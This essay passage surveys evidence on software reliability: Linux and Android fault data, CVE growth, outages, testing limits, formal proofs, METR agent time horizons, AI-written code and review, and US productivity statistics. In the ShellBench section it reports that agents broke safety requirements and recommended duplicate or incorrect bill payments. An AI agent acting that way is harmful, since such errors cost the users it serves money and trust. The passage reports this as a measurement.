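*Faults in Linux 3.x* (Pathak, 2018) continued the record to February 2015, when the kernel had passed 15 million lines. Six kinds of fault declined from 2012 onwards, but the number of faults introduced since 2011 kept climbing. Of 567 new faults, 409 were of one kind, in which the code checks whether a memory address is empty only after using it. Some of these are dangerous and others may just be unnecessary checks, so the trend depends a good deal on how much weight they are given.

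Users may have fared better than the fault counts suggest, because developers fixed the most harmful faults first. Palix and colleagues found that faults lasted 2.9 years on average, but those likely to crash a computer in normal use lasted as little as one year.

### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Some programming languages, notably C and C++, let a program read or write memory it should not. Attackers can use such memory-safety flaws to take control of a device. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most of these mistakes before the program runs. Google's Android team began moving new development to Rust and other memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code in place.

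The number of memory-safety flaws found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). The number fell by a factor of about 1.44 a year, similar to the historical pace of improvement in computer chips.

Android's security as a whole improved more slowly. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Together the figures imply that the total number of vulnerabilities fell from about 293 to 150, an improvement of 14% a year, while the number of other kinds rose from about 70 to 114. Android grew in the meantime, and memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others, so the potential harm probably fell by more than the total number of vulnerabilities.

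It may seem odd that flaws declined so fast while most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. If flaws last L years on average, the density in code of age a is

d(a) = d₀ · e^(−a/L)

With L at 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e²) times fewer flaws per line than new code. If a team stops adding flaws, its old code will therefore get safer even if the team leaves it alone.

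The formula's weak point is L. Researchers can estimate it only from flaws that somebody has found, so the average leaves out those that nobody knew how to look for. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) notes that searches with AI models have recently turned up many old flaws, including 271 that Mozilla patched in a single version of Firefox. Old code may therefore be less safe than the formula implies.

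The results for new code are stronger. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports one memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, which Google's engineers caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for Android's C and C++. One flaw is thin evidence, but even the upper end of the usual 95% interval for a single event is only about 1.1 per million lines. The comparison somewhat favours Rust, because people have had less time to find flaws in newer code and Google is judging its own project, but neither problem could plausibly explain a gap this large.

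Vander Stoep also found that Android's engineers had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often when they wrote them in Rust instead of C++. This finding may matter more for ordinary reliability. Engineers withdraw changes for many kinds of fault, so Rust's benefit seems to extend beyond memory errors.

### Published vulnerabilities and the effort of searching

The most quoted numbers on software quality come from the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each security flaw an identifier. In the monthly data from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the annual total rises from 14,287 in 2020 to 47,801 in 2025, an average of 27% a year. The 2026 total passes 100,000 by 21 November.

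The list can grow because people look harder for flaws, so the fact that it more than doubled in a year doesn't show that software got worse. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for desktop Chrome between January and October 2026, compared with 270 in all of 2025. The number rose because people looked harder, and Chrome is better than it was once Google has fixed the flaws they found.

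The number of published flaws also depends on record-keeping. The Linux project gained the right to issue its own identifiers in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. The code-hosting company GitHub published 785 entries in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, largely by cataloguing flaws it already knew about. Gamblin concluded in May 2026 that changes like these explained nearly all the unexpected growth, and forecast 65,632 entries for the year.

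That was a reasonable account of the first four months, but the count then tripled, from 5,650 in April to 17,004 in October. In Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. His firm could find only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, about 3% of those published. Both can be true, since finders don't have to mention their tools and most of the surge came after June, but attributing most of it to AI remains an expert's judgement.

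The number of flaws that attackers use is a closer measure of harm than the number published. The American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed 245 such flaws in 2025 and 283 in roughly the first ten months of 2026. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 127 in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Adjusted to a full year, the two counts rose by about 40% and 65%, well below the growth in published flaws. VulnCheck, which keeps a much longer list, reports that the share of published flaws that are exploited has held steady at about 1.4%, which would mean that exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total.

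Even data on exploited flaws reflect attackers' behavior as much as programmers' work. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Running software without updates could therefore have become more dangerous even if the software was no more faulty than before.

### Outages and harm per failure

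A single software fault can disrupt many organizations at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on some of them. CrowdStrike's own analysis found that a program expected 21 pieces of data but received only 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

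The next year's outages had different technical causes. In October 2025 two automated processes at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and left an important internet address record empty, which disabled services across one of the company's largest regions. A month later the network company Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file it distributes across its network. The file then exceeded a limit in the program that read it. The program was written in Rust and did not corrupt any memory, but it crashed on an error its programmers had not expected.

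International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) gives no detailed causes for later outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, mentioning only internal problems. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed recent outages partly on patching and configuration changes. He has a commercial interest in this explanation because his company sells protection against such problems, but all three outages with detailed explanations also involved an automatic update or a configuration change.

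The famous cases show how the harm per failure can rise even as software improves. When thousands of organisations each ran their own systems, those systems failed at different times. Many of these organisations now rent the same service, so when it fails, they all lose it at once. However, a handful of famous cases cannot establish a trend in the failure rate.

### Why fixing faults brings diminishing returns

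IBM researcher Edward Adams (1984) studied how often individual faults caused failures in the company's large software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years for a customer running one machine. A very small share of the faults caused most of the failures.

Suppose a program has 10 common faults that each cause a failure once every five years, and 1,000 rare faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years. The common faults together cause 2 failures a year, and the rare ones cause 0.2. Fixing the 10 common faults removes 91% of the failures. Fixing 10 of the rare ones next may take just as much work, but it removes only 1% of the remaining failures.

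Fixes also introduce new faults, so Adams thought that customers often had little to gain from installing a fix for a problem they had never met. But today's advice is to install every security update immediately, because an attacker can deliberately supply the one input in a trillion that triggers a flaw, however rarely ordinary users would meet it by chance.

The number of failures also depends on the number of users. If a million people run a program all year, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on each machine will appear about 200 times that year. A company with a billion customers can therefore receive complaints regularly even if its software is excellent.

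### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Proving that a program almost never fails is harder still. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately the British-based researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, showed that testing cannot prove this for the most demanding uses. Airliner designers, for example, commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

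Suppose testers run a program for T hours under realistic conditions and see no failure. If its true failure rate were λ, the chance of such a clean record would be e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
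|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test lengthens it, and strictly speaking, any change to the program means starting the test again. Faster computers help only where testers can simulate the conditions of use, and testers must then trust that the simulation matches those conditions.

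Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that if testers start with no knowledge that favours one failure rate over another, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year without failure is therefore good evidence that the program will get through the next week, but not the next century.

Having separate teams write several versions of a program, then using the majority output, would make software much more reliable if the versions failed independently. But in a 1986 experiment with 27 versions, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Butler and Finelli argued that establishing independence to the necessary precision would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

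These limits apply to demonstrating reliability, so a program may well be more reliable than anyone can show. Kurzweil's aircraft landing software could be an example.

### Flight software and mathematical proof

Very reliable software exists. The journalist Charles Fishman reported in 1996 that the last three versions of the space shuttle's main flight program had one known error each, in about 420,000 lines of code. A group of 260 people maintained the program for $35 million a year, or about $83 per line. They had one customer and one type of vehicle, and they could spend months planning a small change.

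Formal verification replaces testing with a proof, checked at every step by software, that a program meets a precise specification of what it should do for all possible inputs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools.

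At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving correct the 15 million lines that Linux had reached by 2015 would take some 19,000 person-years, and the kernel would change every few months during the work. Even this estimate is optimistic for code whose parts interact, because it treats difficulty as growing only in proportion to length.

The original seL4 proof covered the C code but assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and a few hundred lines of assembly were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Hardware remains a gap, since the Spectre attacks disclosed in 2018 exploited side effects of processor design that such proofs had left out.

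CompCert, a verified C compiler developed by a team led by Xavier Leroy in France, underwent an unusually hard independent test in 2011. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed millions of random programs to eleven compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. They found a few in the parts of CompCert that its proof did not then cover, but after about six years of processor time they had found no wrong output from the verified part. For this sort of program, proof achieved a reliability that decades of testing had not given rival compilers.

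A proof that code meets its specification cannot show that the specification is right. The flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The design allowed the software to rely on one sensor, so code that matched the design perfectly could still fail this way.

### Essential difficulty and what buyers reward

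The best-known explanation for slow progress is "No Silver Bullet", a 1986 essay by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge IBM operating system. Brooks separated accidental difficulties, which come from clumsy languages and tools, from essential ones, which come from deciding exactly what a complex program should do and how its parts fit together. He predicted that no single innovation would bring a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

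His argument rests on the same arithmetic that limits how much faster a program runs when its work is split among several processors. Removing all accidental difficulties brings a tenfold gain only if they take up at least 90% of the work. The same limit applies to faults. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, so eliminating them all would have cut the total by a factor of about four.

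Brooks's prediction is weaker than people often think. He predicted that no single advance would bring a tenfold gain in ten years, which is 26% a year, and he allowed that several smaller advances could add up. He also thought hardware was the anomaly, because no other technology had ever improved so quickly. The line between essential and accidental difficulties is not fixed either. Before Rust, many programmers regarded memory faults as an unavoidable result of controlling a machine closely, and a defender of Brooks can always classify any remaining difficulty as essential.

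Software also fails because its buyers tolerate failure. They can see a new function before they pay, but they learn how often a program fails only by using it. A company that spends an extra year on testing may lose its customers to a rival. Licences usually limit what the maker must pay when the program fails, so users bear much of the cost.

Some companies make this choice openly. Google's engineers have described setting an "error budget" for each service. If a service promises to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for almost nine hours a year, and a team that has used little of this allowance can release new features faster. Better testing tools then let the team release more features, while the failure rate stays roughly the same. A flat failure rate in such a service reflects what its owners decided to accept, though their ability to prevent failures may have improved a great deal.

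The trade-off is weaker when the safer method also takes less work. On the Android team, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes and were rolled back less often. By 2025 the team was adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Google's own Android code.

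## Tests of AI systems as reliable workers and as makers of reliable software

Lanier's complaint about brittle software can also be made about AI agents, language models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor. An agent may finish a job that takes a programmer a day and then fail at one that takes twenty minutes, so its reliability could be lagging behind its abilities. Whether AI makes software more reliable is a separate question, because careful checking can turn an unreliable worker's output into a reliable product.

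### Horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

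P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, which is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and an agent that succeeds usually takes much less time than that.

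The table gives both horizons for several Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT) models. The first row comes from Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), and the second from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The next three come from METR's data file, as copied in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row gives METR's figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

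| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old task suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new task suite | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 70 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

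The two rows for Claude Opus 4.5 show how rough these numbers are. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, the model's 50% horizon hardly changed, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Long horizons are also uncertain because a model can solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, which leaves METR with little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5 to 66 hours. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

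An 80% horizon can be much shorter than a 50% horizon and still grow as fast. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), METR's original paper on the method, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but it doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 for the 50% horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and Mythos Preview in early 2026, the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 50% horizon at least sixteenfold, although the task suite changed in between.

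Agents have clearly become more reliable on METR's tasks, in the everyday sense that they fail less often at a job of fixed size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at about half of one-hour tasks. A curve of METR's type through the two values for Mythos Preview implies that it fails at roughly a tenth of them, a fivefold drop in little more than a year. The Linux kernel took nearly eight years to cut its faults per line by slightly more than half, though that is a quite different measure.

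### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the two horizons. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon length, as a radioactive substance halves with every half-life:

P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

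The length of task it can do with a success rate q is

T(q) = h · log₂(1/q)

which gives 0.32h for 80%, 0.15h for 90%, h/69 for 99% and h/693 for 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could do tasks of about 5 hours with 80% reliability, but only 14-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

An agent would fail at a constant rate if a long task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed and the agent could not recover from a mistake. Doubling the length of the chain would then square the chance of completing it, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

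In this model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does. Using the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, Ord put the delay at about four years. With a four-month doubling time, it would be about two years. All the horizons grow at the same percentage rate, so someone who needs 99% reliability later sees the same progress as someone who accepts 50%.

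The measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. Every share in the table is below the predicted 0.32, and those for the newer AI models are below 0.2. This discrepancy greatly changes the estimates for higher success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's model turns the 12-hour horizon at 50% into a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's kind of curve, drawn through Claude's 50% and 80% horizons, gives 19 seconds. Both figures are unreliable extrapolations.

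Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He is right about the missing data. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. By the same arithmetic as for software failure rates, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on one kind of task. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would probably fail this test.

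But Marcus goes too far in saying that the 50% graph does not address reliability at all. When the whole curve shifts towards longer tasks, failures on short tasks become rarer too. How much rarer depends on the shape of the curve, and the 80% horizon gives some information about that shape.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The measured success curves fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and by February 2026 Ord had concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But averaging over many tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose that half the tasks are hard, and that an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one. It fails at 27.5% of the tasks in the first hour, 20.5% of those that remain in the second, and 14.8% in the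 third. The average failure rate falls because the agent tends to fail at hard tasks sooner, so a growing share of the remaining tasks are easy.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no horizon curve of the usual kinds can rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks. Repeating the same task can help test whether the rate rises. If each task has a constant failure rate and its runs are independent, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. By the same reasoning, the length at which an agent succeeds four times out of four should be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4.

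Mistakes may compound, so that an agent is more likely to fail the further it gets. Long tasks may instead be harder per hour of human time, which would look the same in these data. Zhao finds statistical support for a rising failure rate in all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result holds for nine of ten models, but for none when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to stop the same tasks at several points and run each version repeatedly.

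Repeated runs also show that a model's reliability can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it always completes can get much better than 50% reliability, while retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

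*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate scores for consistency, robustness to faults and changes, the accuracy of an agent's confidence, and safety. Its consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 when half the runs succeed, 0.64 when 90% do, and 1 when all succeed or all fail. GPT-5's results on the medium-length tasks would score at least 0.67, although the model always failed at a third of them. A high score means that an agent's record on a task is a good guide to whether its next attempt will succeed or fail.

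The best agents are still erratic on everyday office and household tasks. ShellBench, a benchmark built by The OpenClaw Foundation and several partners, tests agents on tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the top model, GPT-6 Astra, passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. If runs were independent and tasks equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 79% of single attempts to pass all three runs on half of the tasks.

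Failures also differ in how much harm they do. About 10% of ShellBench attempts that generally produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement, and in a bill-payment task the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments 40.3% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a success rate alone is a poor guide to risk. It also warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks and the software around the model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% on ShellBench with one set of surrounding software and 38.1% with another.

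### Work that is hard to score

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Press accounts describe continued rapid growth. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

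The same update found that agents were much weaker at tasks where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems such as coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers and reward correct ones automatically.

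Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, had earlier complained that the original tasks were all scored automatically and rarely punished mistakes. He concluded that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. But figures from real work also show progress, though at a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

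These four percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's measure. If tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), fitting curves of the type METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. The estimated 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie outside the range of the data, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, this is a sign that reliability at OpenAI may lag in its rate of improvement as well as its level.

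*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed contractors who did not know the projects, and an expert might have worked up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds much slower growth at OpenAI than METR's trend would suggest.

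Some failures don't depend on a task's length. If 15% of requests are too ambiguous to carry out or run into broken tools, no agent can succeed more than 85% of the time, however short the task. The 80% horizon then becomes very short even if the agent is excellent. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures for such cases and finds that his conclusions hardly change, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

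An AI agent with a modest success rate can still save time. If a task takes a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours, then handing over the task saves time on average when c is less than p·T. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, checking must take less than about 83 minutes. This assumes that the check catches every failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

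### More code, fewer extra releases

Checking also limits how much software people can produce with AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) linked the output of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to records of their AI use. It compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents raised the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%.

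The gain was smaller at each stage closer to users. MIT Sloan summarises the results as up to 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain this with weak links. People still have to decide what to build, review it and put it into service, and AI effort substitutes poorly for theirs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so halving the relative cost of AI effort raises the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 19% (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19).

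Matching reduces the differences between adopters and other developers but cannot remove them all. A developer may start using an agent because a large project is about to begin, and the estimated effect of the agent would then include some of the project's commits. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a random subset access to an older code-completion tool. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The trials support a real gain from the early tools, but they did not test agents and so cannot be used to check the 180% figure.

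### Faults in the extra code

None of these output figures measures reliability, but they suggest why it might suffer. The trade publication LeadDev gives another set of figures from the study by Demirer and colleagues, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. That is about seven times as many lines written for each release. If all that code reached users and faults per line stayed the same, each release would also have about seven times as many new faults. Developers discard or rewrite much of what they produce, so the real increase in faults is probably smaller. But faults per line would still have to fall a lot to keep releases as reliable as before.

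The most detailed evidence on quality comes from one company that had ordered its developers to double their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there. AI came to write about 90% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared code. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

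The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated AI reviews replaced some of the human review, rising from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

Even so, the rate at which developers reverted merged changes stayed flat. AI-written pull requests also merged as often as others after He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size. The flat reversal rate is fairly good news, because a lot of bad code would probably have raised it. But with about three times as many changes, the same rate means about three times as many reversals. Developers also revert a change only when they notice a fault and cannot easily fix it another way, and fewer people were now reading the code. A subtle fault that appears once in several years of use would hardly affect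 the rate.

The findings may not hold elsewhere. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimate that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that American developers post on GitHub, so a company at 90% is unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by people and AI close without explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, they go through 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

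So far, AI coding tools seem to have produced much more code of roughly the same measured quality. This weakens Lanier's suggestion that software gets worse as it grows, at least for one company over a short period, but it does not show that software has become more reliable for its users.

### Repairs and proofs

AI may improve software reliability more by removing old faults. The surge of security fixes in Chrome and Firefox in 2026 is the best sign of this, but the number of fixes does not show how many faults remain.

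Two independent searches of the same program could give an estimate of how many faults it contains. If one finds 100 faults, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, the first search found half of the faults the second found. It probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 200, with 60 undiscovered. The true number would be higher if both searches tend to find the same easy faults. Repeating this on successive versions of a program would show whether AI is reducing the number of faults or new code is adding them as fast as old ones are removed.

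Formal proof suits an unreliable worker unusually well, because a small checking program rejects every invalid step. A wrong proof therefore wastes only computing time, whereas a wrong change to a program may reach its users. An agent that finds a valid proof in 20% of independent attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. Real attempts are not fully independent, though, and more of them won't help on tasks where the agent always fails.

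Proofs that take less labour could therefore extend the reliability of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, to more software. The largest programs would need an enormous reduction in labour. Even if agents did 95% of the work, a proof for the Linux kernel of 2015 would take people about 950 years of labour at seL4's rate, and they would still have to get the specification right.

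## Economic statistics as a test of general acceleration

If technology as a whole were accelerating, the amount people produce in an hour of work should grow by a larger percentage each decade. In the United States that percentage rose from the 1870s to about 1970. It then fell by more than half, and since late 2019 it has been close to its average since 1947. Productivity statistics test the claim about technology as a whole better than a list of appliances does, because statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, which is one reasonable way to decide how much a slowly improving product should count.

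### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output, corrected for inflation, divided by hours worked. It can rise because technology improves, but also because each worker has more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) leaves out the effect of extra machines. Its growth rate is

g(TFP) = g(output) − s · g(capital) − (1 − s) · g(hours)

where s is capital's share of national income. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and s is one third, labour productivity grows by 2% and TFP by 1%.

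TFP is therefore the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Block (2022), in *Technology and Productivity*, objects that capital, labour and TFP are too intertwined to separate in this way. Japanese carmakers, for example, needed fewer hours per car than American ones with similar machines and similarly skilled workers, partly because anyone on the assembly line could stop it to correct a mistake. This was an improvement in organisation rather than an invention, though a broad definition of technology would include it.

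Block's other, more serious objection is that a weak economy can lower measured TFP even if engineers invent as much as ever, because managers find ways to get more from the workers and machines they have when demand is strong. This makes TFP a poor guide to technological progress over a few years, but weak demand is a less convincing explanation for a slowdown that has lasted half a century.

The table combines several series. The rows to 1996 come from Gordon (1999), in *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870*, with labour productivity calculated as output growth minus growth in hours. The next three are figures that Block reports from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The last two are official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and, for November's update, from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

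| Period | Labour productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871–1891 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Gordon |
| 1891–1913 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Gordon |
| 1913–1928 | 1.7 | 1.4 | Gordon |
| 1928–1950 | 1.8 | 1.9 | Gordon |
| 1950–1972 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Gordon |
| 1972–1996 | 1.2 | 0.9 | Gordon |
| 1995–2004 | 2.3 | 1.4 | Block |
| 2005–2014 | 1.3 | 0.5 | Block |
| 2015–2019 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Block |
| late 2007–late 2019 | 1.5 | – | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
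| late 2019–autumn 2026 | 2.2 | – | The Tribune |

The official figures cover only nonfarm businesses, so the latest 2.2% is more fairly compared with 1.5% than with the OECD's 0.9%. Productivity growth has risen since 2019, but only to about its post-1947 average of 2.1%.

Recent figures are also revised considerably. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. According to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026), the government raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3% after the November productivity release. The productivity figure for that quarter will probably rise too, but one quarter changes a seven-year average by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

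### Gordon's single wave

Economists spent decades trying to explain why productivity growth slowed after 1972. The economist Robert Gordon suggested that slow growth might be normal and that the fast growth between 1913 and 1972 was what needed explaining.

Gordon credited four clusters of inventions from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: electricity, including lights and home appliances; the internal-combustion engine, with the aircraft, highways and suburbs that followed; chemistry, from plastics to medicines; and communications and entertainment, from the telephone to television. He thought newer inventions mattered less. The video recorder, for example, combined television and films but had far less effect than either. His 2016 book added urban sanitation, and Krugman reports in his review, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, that Gordon ranked the whole computer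 revolution below any one of the five.

The shape of the wave depends on how economists measure inputs. After Gordon corrected for workers' education and for the kind and amount of capital, TFP grew by roughly 1% a year from 1891 to 1950, by 1.7% to 1.8% from 1950 to 1972, and by 0.2% to 0.3% from 1979 to 1996, which shortens the fast period from six decades to two. The early part of the wave is also uncertain because good price data for 1914 to 1947 hardly exist, but the slowdown after 1972 appears in every version.

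Gordon's explanation has a problem with timing. Practical electric lamps date from about 1880, but productivity growth peaked about seventy years later. If computers followed the same schedule, the microprocessor, introduced in 1971, would have its greatest effect in the 2040s, and 1999 would have been too early to judge the effect of computers.

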